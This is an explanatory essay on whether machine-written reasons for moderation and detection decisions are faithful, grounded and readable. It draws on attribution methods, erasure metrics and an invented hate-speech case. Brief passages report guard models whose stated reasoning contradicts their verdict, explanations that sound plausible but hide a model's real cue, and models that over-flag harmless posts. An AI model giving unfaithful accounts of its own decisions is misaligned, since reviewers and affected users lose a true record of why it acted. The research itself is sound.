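# Faithfulness, groundedness and readability of machine-generated explanations for automated detection decisions

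## Automated detection decisions, their explanations and the three criteria

An automated detection decision is a label that software gives to a piece of content, such as "hateful", "fraudulent", "written by AI" or "unsafe". Social networks use these decisions to screen posts, schools use them to check essays, and AI companies use them to screen users' prompts and their models' responses. Many of these systems return only a label or a number. More and more also return a reason, which can be wrong even when the label is right.

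Explanations for moderation decisions matter more as fewer people review the content. Meta has been replacing human moderators with AI systems, and *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports complaints from its staff that the systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down posts they should leave up. Meta responds that in its latest tests the systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10 percent more violations. Both accounts could be true, but someone who loses a post or has to review its removal still needs to know whether the removal was a mistake, and the stated reason is the natural place to start.

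### From post to score to label

A classifier is a model that takes in content and returns a score for each category it covers. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to a free screening service for developers, describes a typical classifier. Each score lies between 0 and 1, and a higher score means more confidence that the content belongs to the category. In the guide's sample output, a still from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and the service flags it only for violence.

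A threshold turns the score into a label. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) used a typical procedure on posts from the social network Bluesky. It ran a small safety model, Shieldstral, ten times on each post, once for each of ten harm labels. If all ten scores fell below 0.5, the post counted as safe; otherwise it received the label with the highest score.

The platform then decides whether to act. OpenAI tells developers to treat its scores as signals for their own policy and to avoid blocking content automatically based on them. *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (Horne, 2026) describes Reddit's Rules Hub, which uses a language model to judge whether a post violates the intent of a community's rule. Volunteer moderators decide in advance whether a suspected violation is sent to a review queue, filtered or removed immediately, and they can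 inspect logs of why the system acted.

A post's removal has more than one explanation because it depends on the platform's threshold and settings as well as the classifier's score. A platform removes a post that scores 0.91 if its threshold is 0.5, but leaves it up if the threshold is 0.95. Most explanation methods explain the score but not the threshold or the settings.

A detection decision needs a reason even when the classifier's overall accuracy is good. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) trained a toxicity classifier on comments from news sites, and it classified 94 percent of 4,000 test comments correctly. However, most of those comments were harmless. Of the 314 that the classifier flagged, 118 (more than a third) were not toxic according to the dataset's own labels.

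Developers usually train classifiers on thousands of examples that people have labelled under a written policy. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the traditional classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer it from the examples. Some newer systems do take the policy as an input. They are a type of guard model, a model that screens prompts, replies or posts against a safety policy.

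### Where the reasons come from

Highlighted words come from attribution methods, which give each word of the input a weight for its contribution to the score. SHAP, short for Shapley Additive Explanations, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players, treating the words as the players and the score as the payout. A word's weight is the average change in the score when that word is added, taken over all the orders in which the words could be added. *LLMs for Explainable AI* (Bilal, Ebert and Lin, 2025) gives the example of a spam filter, where the word "free" might push the score up. LIME, another common method, makes many altered copies of the text, records the score of each, and fits a simple model whose coefficients serve as the weights.

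Integrated Gradients needs access to the inside of the classifier. It starts from a blank baseline input x′, moves by small steps to the real input x, and adds up how steeply the score F responds to each word along the way:

attribution(xᵢ) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

*MUTEX* (2026), a detector of toxic passages in Urdu, uses this formula to highlight words for moderators. All of these explanations are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after the decision without changing the classifier.

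The methods can disagree. When Dhara and Sheth applied two of them to their classifier, SHAP put most of the weight on a few explicit words, while Integrated Gradients spread it across the comment. They compared the methods by reading selected cases, so the comparison does not show which is more accurate. Still, the words identified as driving the score depend partly on the method used.

A current product of this kind is Advanced Scan from GPTZero, which sells a detector of AI-written text. Advanced Scan highlights sentences that pushed the result towards "AI" in yellow and those that pushed it towards "human" in green. Adam writes in *How We're Making Advanced Scan Highlighting Even More Accurate* that the software tests variations of sentences within chunks of a few hundred words. Sentences without a highlight can also affect the result, according to GPTZero's help page.

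A second model can also write the explanation in ordinary prose after the classifier has made its decision. An, Ng and colleagues (2026) built such a pipeline for scam messages in *Grounded but Misleading*. A detector scores the message, a variant of SHAP picks the ten most influential words, and the language model GPT-5.2 writes the warning from the message and those words. GPT-5.2 has no access to the detector's computation beyond those ten words.

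GPTZero uses a version of this. In *Introducing Natural Language Explanations in Advanced Scan*, Thomas describes how the company mined a large collection of human and AI texts for distinguishing features, such as "Monotonous Syntax" and "Personal Tone", and now attaches descriptions of them to the highlighted sentences. A separate classifier that used only these features reached about 90 percent accuracy. This is decent evidence that the features distinguish AI text from human text, but it doesn't show that the main detector relies on them, and Thomas appropriately calls them "potential contributing reasons". Reddit's removal reasons are even less closely tied to the decision. When a moderator removes a post, AI suggests a reason based on the post and the community's existing list of reasons (PiunikaWeb, 2026), so the suggestion would presumably be the same whatever had led to the removal.

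The model that makes a decision can also write the reason for it, and this reason is called a self-explanation. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model that anyone can download, takes a policy and a piece of content and reasons in text before it gives a verdict. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) also shows developers how to request a short rationale after the verdict. In the guide's sample output, the model marks a violation, lists the rule identifiers, and adds a sentence about a comparison of a protected group to animals. One decision can therefore come with two explanations, the reasoning before the verdict and the rationale after it.

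An explanation can only have influenced the verdict if it was written first, and *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) argues that even then the verdict is often already fixed. The reasoning can also contradict the verdict. *ConsisGuard* (2026) describes guard models that recognise a harmful intent in their reasoning and then output "safe". Writing out the reasoning also takes longer. In tests reported in *ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026), one guard model took 2.6 seconds on average without written reasoning and 11.6 seconds with it. To save time, *ADAGUARD* proposes that the model write reasoning only for the cases it predicts to be hard, which leaves the other verdicts without any.

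### Computation, evidence and reader

An explanation of an automated detection decision can be judged by three criteria. It is faithful if it accurately describes the computation that produced the label, grounded if the evidence supports it, and readable if it meets the needs of its reader.

An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning of the underlying model, according to a definition from Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg that Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) adopt in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*. Nobody has a readable record of that reasoning to compare an explanation with, so researchers look for observable consequences. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. More formal tests delete the words that an explanation names and measure how much the model's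 score changes.

GPTZero appeals to the same idea in its marketing. Adam writes in *A New Dawn of More Meaningful AI Text Detection* that users can expect the highlights to be faithful, because removing a passage marked as human raises the AI score and removing one marked as AI lowers it. The company is more careful on another page, where it warns that removing a sentence with a high AI weight will not always lower the score, since the model processes the document as a whole and other sentences can take over the missing one's role. A highlight can represent a sentence's average influence fairly well but still poorly predict the effect of a particular edit.

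Groundedness is whether the content, the policy or something the system recorded supports each claim in the explanation. A moderator can check this without examining the model, for example by looking for a quoted phrase in the post. But nobody can check a claim against something the system failed to record. *MuninAI* (2026), a study of an AI research assistant, found no difference between two versions of the system while its logs of retrieved documents were incomplete. The difference appeared once the researchers reran the same questions with full logs.

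Readability depends on the reader. OpenAI says that the raw reasoning of gpt-oss-safeguard is meant for developers and safety practitioners, not general users. A trace of several hundred words that cites rule identifiers may suit an engineer debugging a policy but be useless to the person whose post was removed.

Researchers often measure readability and groundedness with an LLM judge, a language model that grades explanations against a written rubric. *FaithLens* (2025), for example, uses a judge to score readability from 1 to 5. Its rubric covers whether the explanation follows a logical sequence, avoids ambiguity and would let the user correctly understand why the model reached its prediction. The judge receives only the task and the explanation, so it cannot check whether that understanding would be correct. LLM judges also have known biases. An and colleagues list sensitivity to fluency,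 length and the order of the options, and a preference for text that the judging model wrote itself.

Plausibility is the property that people most often mistake for faithfulness. Agarwal and colleagues call an explanation plausible if it is coherent with human reasoning and understanding. Readers who cannot inspect the model's computation judge whether the stated reason would be a good one and, if so, assume it is the real one. Language models are very good at producing plausible explanations, which Agarwal and colleagues attribute to training on huge amounts of human text and on human feedback. Neither requires the explanation to match what happened inside the model. Plausibility also differs from readability, since a reader can understand an explanation without believing it.

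### One post, four explanations

An invented case shows how an explanation can meet one criterion and fail another. Someone writes a forty-word post saying that people of a named nationality "should go back where they came from". A traditional classifier gives it a hate score of 0.91, above the threshold of 0.5, and so labels it "hateful". Most of the score comes from the word that names the nationality, and the phrase about going back adds little.

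A group's name can be a legitimate factor in the decision. OpenAI describes training its moderation model on template sentences that are hateful when the subject is a demographic group and safe when it is an object such as a "black blanket". The worry in the invented case is that the rest of the sentence hardly affected the decision, in which case the classifier might also flag a post wishing the same people a happy holiday.

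Four explanations are on offer:

- **A** quotes the phrase and cites the platform's rule against calls for exclusion.
- **B** states that the word for the nationality drove the score.
- **C** lists a correct weight for each of the forty words.
- **D** states, in fluent prose, that the post threatens violence.

| | Faithful | Grounded | Readable | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
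| B | Yes | Yes, in the recorded weights, but it cites no rule | Yes | Barely |
| C | Yes | Yes, in the recorded weights, but it cites no rule | Only to a specialist | Hard to judge |
| D | No | No | Yes | Yes, until the reader checks the post |

D is easy to refute for anyone who has the post in front of them, but a moderator working through a long queue may not check. B is true but will satisfy almost nobody, because the person who wrote the post learns that the software reacted to a nationality, which sounds more like an admission of fault than a reason. B is also the only one of the four sentences that would make it plain to an engineer that something is wrong. C contains the same information, but finding it takes patience.

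Explanation A is the hard case because it is an excellent justification of the label but a false account of what the classifier did. The post contains the phrase, and the phrase falls under an existing rule, but the phrase added little to the classifier's decision and the rule was never among its inputs. The charge of unfaithfulness would not apply if A were meant only as a justification, but "your post was flagged because it says this" is an ordinary way to phrase such a notice, and most people would take it as a report of what happened.

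### Two meanings of "faithful"

"Faithfulness" has two meanings in the research literature. GPTZero and Agarwal and colleagues use it for explanations that are true to the model, while others use it for explanations that are true to a source. In *RAGing Against Misogyny*, Crescenzi, Muti and colleagues (2026) generated explanations of veiled misogyny in Italian and English posts and had two annotators grade the "faithfulness" of each from 0 to 2. An explanation received the top grade if it identified the hidden assumption with clear support from the retrieved evidence, and a zero if it was unsupported, contradicted the text or invented content. The scale does not cover how the model reached its label. Similarly, MuninAI's "faithfulness" score is the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved documents support, and the "faithfulness hallucination" in the subtitle of FaithLens is a claim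 that its source document does not support.

Explanation A would earn full marks for faithfulness on a scale like that of Crescenzi and colleagues, adapted to hate speech, but it fails by Jacovi and Goldberg's definition. A high "faithfulness" score in a paper's abstract can therefore have either meaning, and only the description of the measurement shows which. The source-based sense is already called groundedness, so keeping "faithful" for the relation to the model avoids confusion.

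## The case for putting faithfulness first

People act on an explanation as if it described the model, so a false explanation can mislead them even when it sounds sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation reflects the model's reasoning. The explanation then has legal consequences, and they write that a plausible but unfaithful one "may be the worst-case scenario".

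Jacovi and Goldberg do not spell out why a convincing but false explanation would be worse than an obviously bad one, but the reason is easy to see. A judge who reads nonsense will probably ignore it and be left with a prediction that nobody has checked, whereas a convincing falsehood makes the judge think the checking is done. In a 2019 study by Kaur and colleagues, which Jacovi and Goldberg cite, even experts trusted explanations too much.

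Explanation A in the invented hate speech case could mislead a moderator in the same way. It quotes the phrase about going back where they came from and cites a rule, although the word for the nationality produced most of the score. If the person who wrote the post appeals, a moderator will find the phrase, agree that it breaks the rule and close the case. That may well be the right outcome for this post, but the moderator now has a false belief about the classifier and will apply it to the next one.

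Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe a very similar case. A reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and is "disappointed" only that it is so short. To label the review, a selector picks out some of its words and a predictor chooses the label from those words alone. Suppose that in the training data "Iran" goes with negative reviews more reliably than "disappointed" does, because people also write "not disappointed". Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would then flip the label to positive. But people avoid giving a country's name as their reason, so a selector that has learned to imitate human reasons will leave it out too. It infers a negative label from "Iran" but passes "disappointed" to the predictor. A developer who looks at the highlight would think the model had made an innocent mistake about the word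 "disappointed".

The example is fictional, but it shows how training for plausibility can hide the very reasons people would object to. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that pursuing plausibility is an ethical issue. A reader wants to understand the decision, while an explanation built to persuade serves a different goal, and the two goals differ most when the model is wrong.

A US rule already requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. Under the official interpretation, those reasons must describe factors "actually considered or scored". In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) write that the rule is partly meant to discourage discrimination, because lenders who have to explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. The rule would achieve little if a lender could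 give a harmless reason when the real one was a protected characteristic.

The case for putting faithfulness first is strongest where someone will use the explanation to judge, correct or contest the model. For other purposes, faithfulness may not be the most important criterion. Jacovi and Goldberg write that plausibility and faithfulness are useful for different things, and they mainly demand that researchers stop confusing the two.

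### Evidence that does not count

In their guidelines, Jacovi and Goldberg first ask researchers to say which property they are evaluating. They then rule out four kinds of evidence that look relevant to faithfulness.

Human ratings measure an explanation's plausibility, meaning whether the reason it gives seems a good one. They can't measure its faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge that would not need the explanation. A panel of moderators would probably prefer A to B, but their preference would not be evidence about the classifier.

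Human "gold" answers, such as passages that annotators have marked as the correct reasons, have a related problem. They record what the model should have relied on, which may not be what it did rely on. An explanation method also has to work for wrong predictions, and there may be no good reason for a wrong prediction. For example, Dhara and Sheth's toxicity classifier flagged 118 comments that were not toxic. An annotator would find no toxic words to mark in those comments, but something in each one made the classifier flag it.

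In their guidelines, Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against trusting a model because its designers call it "inherently interpretable". They say that such a claim needs the same tests as any post-hoc method. Attention is the best-known case. Many language models compute attention weights, which control how much each word contributes to the next step of processing. Researchers once read these weights directly as explanations, but later studies cast doubt on that reading.

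Jacovi and Goldberg's follow-up paper gives some evidence for this warning. Models with a selector and a predictor seem faithful by construction, because the predictor receives only the highlighted words. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate network to predict such a model's label from the positions of the highlights alone. On film reviews with two possible labels, it was correct 69 percent of the time for one design and 54 percent for another, where chance is 50 percent. The positions the selector chooses therefore carry some information about the label. They acknowledge that this does not prove the predictor uses that information, but nothing in the design prevents it from doing so.

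The last and least intuitive guideline is that better human performance with an explanation is not evidence that the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg defend it with a thought experiment. A system shows its users a heat map, which colours the words of a text by their supposed importance. The system colours random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon find the first kind of map more convincing, so they accept the right answers and question the wrong ones, and their performance improves. Yet every map is unfaithful, because the coloured words and marks had no special role in the decision.

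The heat map in this scenario is presented as an explanation but works as a confidence signal. It could be valuable to a moderator with a long queue, and a company might reasonably ship it, but it would be useless to an engineer trying to find out why the system makes mistakes. Jacovi and Goldberg admit that the scenario is extreme, but point out that any correlation between how plausible the explanations look and how often the model is right would have some of the same effect.

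### Three assumptions and their tests

If researchers can't use ratings, gold answers or user performance to test faithfulness, they need another test. Jacovi and Goldberg surveyed the existing tests and found that they depend on three assumptions, which researchers rarely state.

The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that always make the same predictions. Researchers test a method by training a second model to copy the first model's predictions while producing different explanations. If they succeed, they have a counterexample to the method's faithfulness.

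The same assumption allows a simpler test when the explanation can itself make decisions, as a short list of rules can. Researchers run the rules and the model on the same inputs and count how often they agree, a measure called fidelity. When the explanation is not a program, people can use it to predict what the model decided. In this test, called forward simulation, they see the input and the explanation but not the model. This doesn't break the guideline against human ratings, because participants make predictions that can be wrong and don't rate the explanation's quality. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* uses language models as the predictors and reports that about 7 percent of the explanations from leading models led every predictor to the wrong answer.

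The model assumption is doubtful as a general claim, because two models can make the same predictions through different reasoning. For example, two hate speech classifiers could agree on a whole test set while one relies on slurs and the other on sentence structure.

The *prediction assumption* applies the same idea within one model, holding that the model makes similar decisions on two similar inputs exactly when its reasoning about them is similar. An explanation method should therefore give similar explanations for two nearly identical posts with the same label. If someone changes "came from" to "come from" and the score stays at 0.91, but the highlight moves from the nationality to the word "should", the method fails the test. A single failure can disprove faithfulness, but proving it would take a very large number of cases. The test is harder to run on text than on images, because a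 researcher can brighten every pixel slightly, but there is no equally small change to a word, and replacing one can change what the sentence means.

The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. Without it, a heat map could not be faithful, because one weight per word cannot show that a word matters only next to another. Under this assumption, researchers can test an explanation's faithfulness by erasure. They delete the words the explanation ranks highest and expect the decision to change, or delete those it ranks lowest and expect the decision to stay the same.

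Jacovi and Goldberg say that they do not necessarily endorse this independence assumption, and hate speech shows why. A group's name and the words "should go back" may each be harmless in most sentences but hateful together. A good classifier would respond to the combination, so the assumption is least realistic for good classifiers, though erasure can still be informative about bad ones.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

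Two measures have become the standard form of the erasure test. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed them as part of a benchmark that was meant to make explanation methods comparable. Let x be the full text, r the rationale, and m the model's probability for the label it gave to the full text. Then:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

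High comprehensiveness means that the model's confidence falls when the rationale is removed, which suggests that the rationale influenced the prediction. A negative value means that the model's confidence rose. For sufficiency, confusingly, a low value is better because it means that the rationale alone brings the model close to its original confidence, and a perfectly sufficient rationale scores zero.

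The two measures test different claims. Shanklin and colleagues point out that highlighting words can mean either that the decision depended on them or that they were enough for it. The measures can also rank the same two explanations in opposite order. This is one of several problems with erasure tests covered in a later section.

Both formulas need a definite set of words, but methods such as LIME give every word a weight. DeYoung and colleagues therefore select the highest-weighted words, taking the same number that people marked on average in that dataset. Alternatively, they delete the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of the words in turn and average the results.

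ERASER brought together seven existing datasets, including film reviews, fact-checking claims and reports of medical trials, all with passages that people had marked as supporting the right answer. DeYoung and colleagues could measure both agreement with human reasons and faithfulness, and the two measures often ranked the methods differently. On film reviews, attention weights scored 0.417 for agreement with the human passages and LIME scored 0.280. On comprehensiveness, one of the two faithfulness measures, LIME scored 0.187 and attention 0.129, against 0.058 for words ranked at random. The model and its predictions were the same throughout, so the differences come from the explanation methods. Attention matched the human passages better on five of the seven datasets, while LIME did better on both faithfulness measures on all seven.

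This is good evidence that agreement with human reasons cannot substitute for faithfulness. It is weaker evidence that LIME is faithful, because both LIME and the faithfulness measures work by deleting words. DeYoung and colleagues call how to measure faithfulness an open question and offer their formulas as a starting point.

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) applied the two measures to hate speech detection. Its dataset has 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and named the groups it targeted. For hateful and offensive posts, they also highlighted the words that justified the label. They highlighted between five and six words per post on average, so Mathew and colleagues applied the erasure tests to each model's top five words.

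The most accurate classifier, a version of Google's language model BERT also trained on the human highlights, labelled 69.8 percent of the test posts correctly. It had the best comprehensiveness in the study (0.500) with LIME as the explanation method, but the worst sufficiency (0.160) with attention. The model whose explanations agreed best with the human highlights was smaller and had an accuracy of 62.9 percent. A platform could therefore end up with a different system, or the same system with a different explanation method, depending on whether it chose by accuracy, plausibility or faithfulness.

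HateXplain also illustrates the guideline about gold answers. Workers highlighted nothing in posts they considered normal, so when a classifier wrongly flags one of those posts, the dataset contains no human explanation to compare with the classifier's. Erasure tests can still be used in these cases because they need only the text and the model.

### A shortcut that one explanation hides

The full text of the invented post scores 0.91 for hate, and the platform's threshold is 0.5. To apply the measures, an engineer deletes the phrase that explanation A quotes and reruns the classifier, then runs it on the phrase alone. The engineer repeats both tests with the word that explanation B names.

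| Words tested | Score without them | Score on them alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The phrase about going back (A) | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.91 − 0.85 = 0.06 | 0.91 − 0.40 = 0.51 |
| The word for the nationality (B) | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.91 − 0.22 = 0.69 | 0.91 − 0.88 = 0.03 |

B scores much better on both measures. Deleting the phrase barely changes the classifier's score, while deleting the single word takes it below the threshold. The word alone also scores almost as high as the full post. A classifier that responded to the combination of a group and a demand for its exclusion would give the word alone a low score, so this one has apparently learned the shortcut of treating the nationality as a sign of hate, whatever the sentence says about it.

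Explanation B helps a moderator predict other mistakes. If the word alone scores 0.88, harmless posts that name the nationality may cross the threshold too. The table also shows that the post scores only 0.22 without the word, so a post such as "that lot next door should go back where they came from" may get through. Unlike explanation A, B gives a moderator reason to search the removal log for the nationality, send those posts to a review queue and ask for the classifier to be retrained.

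Real classifiers have had this fault. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, trained BERT on about 24,000 posts from Gab. They then estimated each word's importance by masking it, varying the words around it, and averaging the change in the score. Alongside slurs, the twenty most important words included "muslim", "jews" and "mexican". They also ran the classifier on 12,500 *New York Times* texts that contained such group names, which they assumed to be free of hate speech. It labelled about 22 percent of them hateful, including a sentence about ethnic hatred among Africans.

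The explanation then became part of the repair. Kennedy and colleagues retrained the classifier with a penalty on the importance of group names:

L = L′ + α Σ φ(w)²

Here L′ is the ordinary training error, the sum runs over the group names w in the text, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α at 1, accuracy on the newspaper texts rose from 77.8 to 90.1 percent. On Gab, the F1 score for detecting hate, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell from 67.9 to 66.7, well within the variation between training runs. Deleting the group names from all the texts gave nearly the same accuracy on the newspaper texts but lowered F1 on Gab to 63.4, presumably because hate speech often can't be recognised without knowing its target.

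In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested more systematically whether attributions reveal this kind of bias. They replaced the group named in a comment with another group and recorded how far the classifier's score moved. For the better attribution methods, the score moved further when the method had put more weight on the group's name. In 4,000 decisions on comments that mentioned race, scores moved by an average of 5.02 points out of 100 in the half with the highest weights and by 0.09 in the other half.

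Language models that judged the same decisions did much worse. Qwen3-4B, which had made the decisions, called only 86 of them biased, and those moved less than the rest. The much larger GPT-OSS-120B called 399 biased, and those moved by an average of 4.42, but the ones it called unbiased still moved by 2.35. A model's fluent opinion about whether a decision was biased cannot replace information about what drove the decision.

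Wang and colleagues also ran a small study in which people used attributions to judge how far 48 predictions relied on racial bias. The correlation between their judgements and the measured bias ranged from −0.08 to 0.43, depending on the attribution method, and was only 0.12 for the method participants found easiest to interpret. With six annotators, this result is only suggestive, but it fits the view that an explanation's ease of use is a poor predictor of how well it helps people find faults.

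Two of their other results limit the argument. The methods that scored best on comprehensiveness and sufficiency were not reliably the best at finding bias, so a good score on those measures does not guarantee that a method will find it. Attributions were also poor at picking the fairest of several models, and swapping the groups on a validation set worked better. An explanation like B is most useful for revealing a word that nobody suspected, but a platform that already suspects a particular word should run the swap directly.

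Newer systems still flag harmless posts, and the errors alone don't show why. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, reports that two general-purpose language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, flagged a harmless post in which someone wrote about themselves. The models could have reacted to a single word. But Llama flagged 85 percent of all the harmless content in the benchmark, and Mistral 40 percent, so the error may instead reflect a general tendency to over-flag. The remedies differ, since a higher threshold may reduce general over-flagging but do little about a reaction to a single word. A faithful explanation could show which cause was responsible, while one that is only plausible probably wouldn't.

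Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that relying on vocabulary makes systems flag harmless uses of marked words and miss harm that uses none. They tested five open systems, including two current guard models, in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at separating hateful posts from harmless look-alikes. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, an online safety company, but they used public test suites. Their tests show that the systems confuse the two kinds of post, but don't identify which words are responsible in a given case. A moderator would need a faithful explanation for that.

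### How faithful is faithful enough?

One objection to requiring faithfulness is that no explanation is completely faithful, so the requirement is impossible to meet. Jacovi and Goldberg largely accept the premise, and they call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". An explanation short enough to read approximates a computation with millions or billions of parameters, so it has to leave something out. There are more possible computations than short explanations, so some different computations must share an explanation. For any method, a determined critic can find inputs where the explanation does not match the computation. Jacovi and Goldberg complain that much of the literature consists of such counterexamples.

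Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree instead of a yes-or-no question. They argue that researchers should be able to say a method is faithful enough to be useful, and they suggest two ways to divide up the question.

The faithfulness of an explanation method can vary by model and task. Highlighted words might be faithful enough for a spam filter that reacts to a few words, but not for a detector of veiled insults, whose decision depends on how the whole sentence fits together. The ERASER results vary widely between tasks. LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.437 on pairs of short sentences and 0.006 on full-length medical articles, but DeYoung and colleagues used different models for the two, so the gap cannot be attributed to the task alone.

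The other is by region of the input space, meaning a group of similar inputs or even a single one. A platform might find that its highlights pass erasure tests on short posts with an explicit slur but fail on long sarcastic ones. It could then present highlights as the cause of the decision only for the short posts. For the others, it could name the rule without claiming to know what the classifier reacted to.

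This reply is sensible but incomplete, because Jacovi and Goldberg gave no number for "enough" and left the formal definition for the field to work out. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explanation methods, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem. Shanklin and colleagues doubt that a single standard will ever fit all uses. They take faithfulness to mean that an explanation's claim about the model is accurate, and that claim depends on the explanation's purpose. An evaluator should therefore identify the claim before choosing a measure.

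A graded standard can be enough to judge the explanation in a removal notice. "Your post was flagged because it says this" is most naturally read as a claim that the decision depended on the quoted words, so the relevant test is to delete them. Without the phrase quoted in explanation A, the invented post still scores 0.85 and the platform still flags it, whereas without the word quoted in explanation B, the score falls to 0.22 and the platform no longer flags it. Many explanations remain open to argument under a graded standard, but there is little doubt that explanation A is unfaithful.

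## The case for groundedness in the content, the policy and the record

A court gives reasons so that other people can check its decision. The losing party or an appeal court can compare the judgment with the statute and the evidence without knowing what the judge was thinking. If the evidence supports the findings and the statute covers them, the decision stands, even if the judge reached it by instinct and found the reasons afterwards.

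The case for putting groundedness first is that moderation explanations exist to justify decisions, like the statements of reasons that EU law requires platforms to send. They should therefore be judged by whether a third party can check them against the post, the rule and the stored evidence. Someone who appeals a removal wants to know whether the post broke a rule. In the invented hate speech case, explanation A answers that question by quoting the phrase about going back and citing the rule against calls for exclusion. A reviewer with the post and the policy open can check it in a minute. Explanation B, that the word for the nationality drove the score, is true, but a reviewer would need access to the classifier to check it. It also doesn't justify the removal, because no rule forbids naming a nationality.

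B has another weakness. If the classifier also flagged a post wishing the same people a happy holiday, the faithful explanation would be the same for both posts, so a reviewer could not use it to decide which removal to reverse. A grounded explanation would let the reviewer decide, because the holiday post contains nothing that breaks a rule. A platform that acted only when it could give a grounded reason would leave that post up.

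Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CST*, apply this idea to a tool that ranks online discussions by risk and selects messages for moderators to read. They count only original messages and their locations as evidence, not a model's rationale. They ask whether a moderator can find the cited message and its context in the thread, rather than whether an explanation is faithful. The reply "I agree." can support either an attempt to exclude someone or a person objecting to it, so the tool links each message to the one it answers. In their user study, reviewers took at least 27.3 percent less time with messages grouped by topic than with a reference display, and their decisions were at least 94.7 percent accurate. The study compared ways of displaying evidence, so it doesn't show that checkable evidence helps moderators more than a faithful account of the score would.

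### The content

Researchers differ on what it means for content to support an explanation. In *Beyond Binary Classification*, De Grazia, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2026) collected 828 Spanish-language videos from TikTok, YouTube Shorts and BitChute, a video site with little moderation, and tested how well language models recognise sexism in them. They then compared explanations by the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with those by three experts, who each wrote justifications of 35 to 50 words for 35 videos. The experts later rated human and model explanations from 1 to 5, without knowing which were which and never for videos they had written about. An explanation was grounded if a viewer could verify its claims in the video and it contained nothing fabricated.

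Two of the experts each gave the human and model explanations the same average score for groundedness (4.34 from one expert, 4.40 from the other). The third gave the human explanations 4.17 and the model's 3.91, a difference that was not statistically significant. Each expert rated so few videos that the study could easily have missed a modest difference, but its results don't suggest that the model invented things much more often than the experts did.

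The reasons for the experts' ratings are harder to identify. One video mocks the idea of male privilege. According to the model's explanation, the video minimises structural inequalities and reinforces stereotypes. A human expert wrote that it presents men as having riskier jobs, retiring later and often losing custody of their children. The human explanation looks easier to verify, yet the rater gave it 2 for groundedness and gave the model's explanation 4. This is only one pair of ratings, but a single score for a whole explanation doesn't show which claim the rater found unsupported.

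An explanation can also be fully grounded yet leave out the worst part of the content. De Grazia and colleagues found that Claude often missed the objectification of women when it appeared only in the images. In one video, the speaker tells men to master a cold and calculating gaze while the images hypersexualise a woman's body, and the model struggles to recognise anything beyond the stereotype in the words. An explanation that mentioned only the stereotype would contain nothing false and could score 5.

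Some posts can't be understood without outside knowledge. Crescenzi and colleagues gave a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, passages from Wikipedia, a slang dictionary or two feminist books to help it explain veiled misogyny. One Italian comment recommended dignified silence under a post praising Elena Cecchettin, who had spoken publicly after her sister's murder. Without retrieved passages, the model produced the explanation that the comment assumed women are exploited to attract audiences. With the Wikipedia article on the murder, it produced the more accurate explanation that the comment assumed women who speak publicly about their suffering are not dignified. The content a reviewer needs therefore includes the post's context and sometimes the news behind it.

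The guidelines for annotators in that study put the scale from 0 to 2 under a single heading, "Faithfulness / groundedness". The average scores were:

| Passages given to the model | Italian posts | English posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.590 | 1.345 |
| Wikipedia | 0.659 | 1.083 |
| Slang dictionary | 0.765 | 1.304 |
| Feminist books | 0.925 | 1.360 |

Retrieval significantly improved the Italian explanations but made no significant difference in English, where more of the posts contain slurs or explicit jokes and need less background. Even the best Italian average was below 1, the grade for a partly grounded explanation. Accurate passages also don't always help. For one English post, the model received the correct definition of an insult used by incels, but its explanation was about promiscuity and missed the point of the joke.

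The two annotators, both members of the research team, agreed only moderately. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

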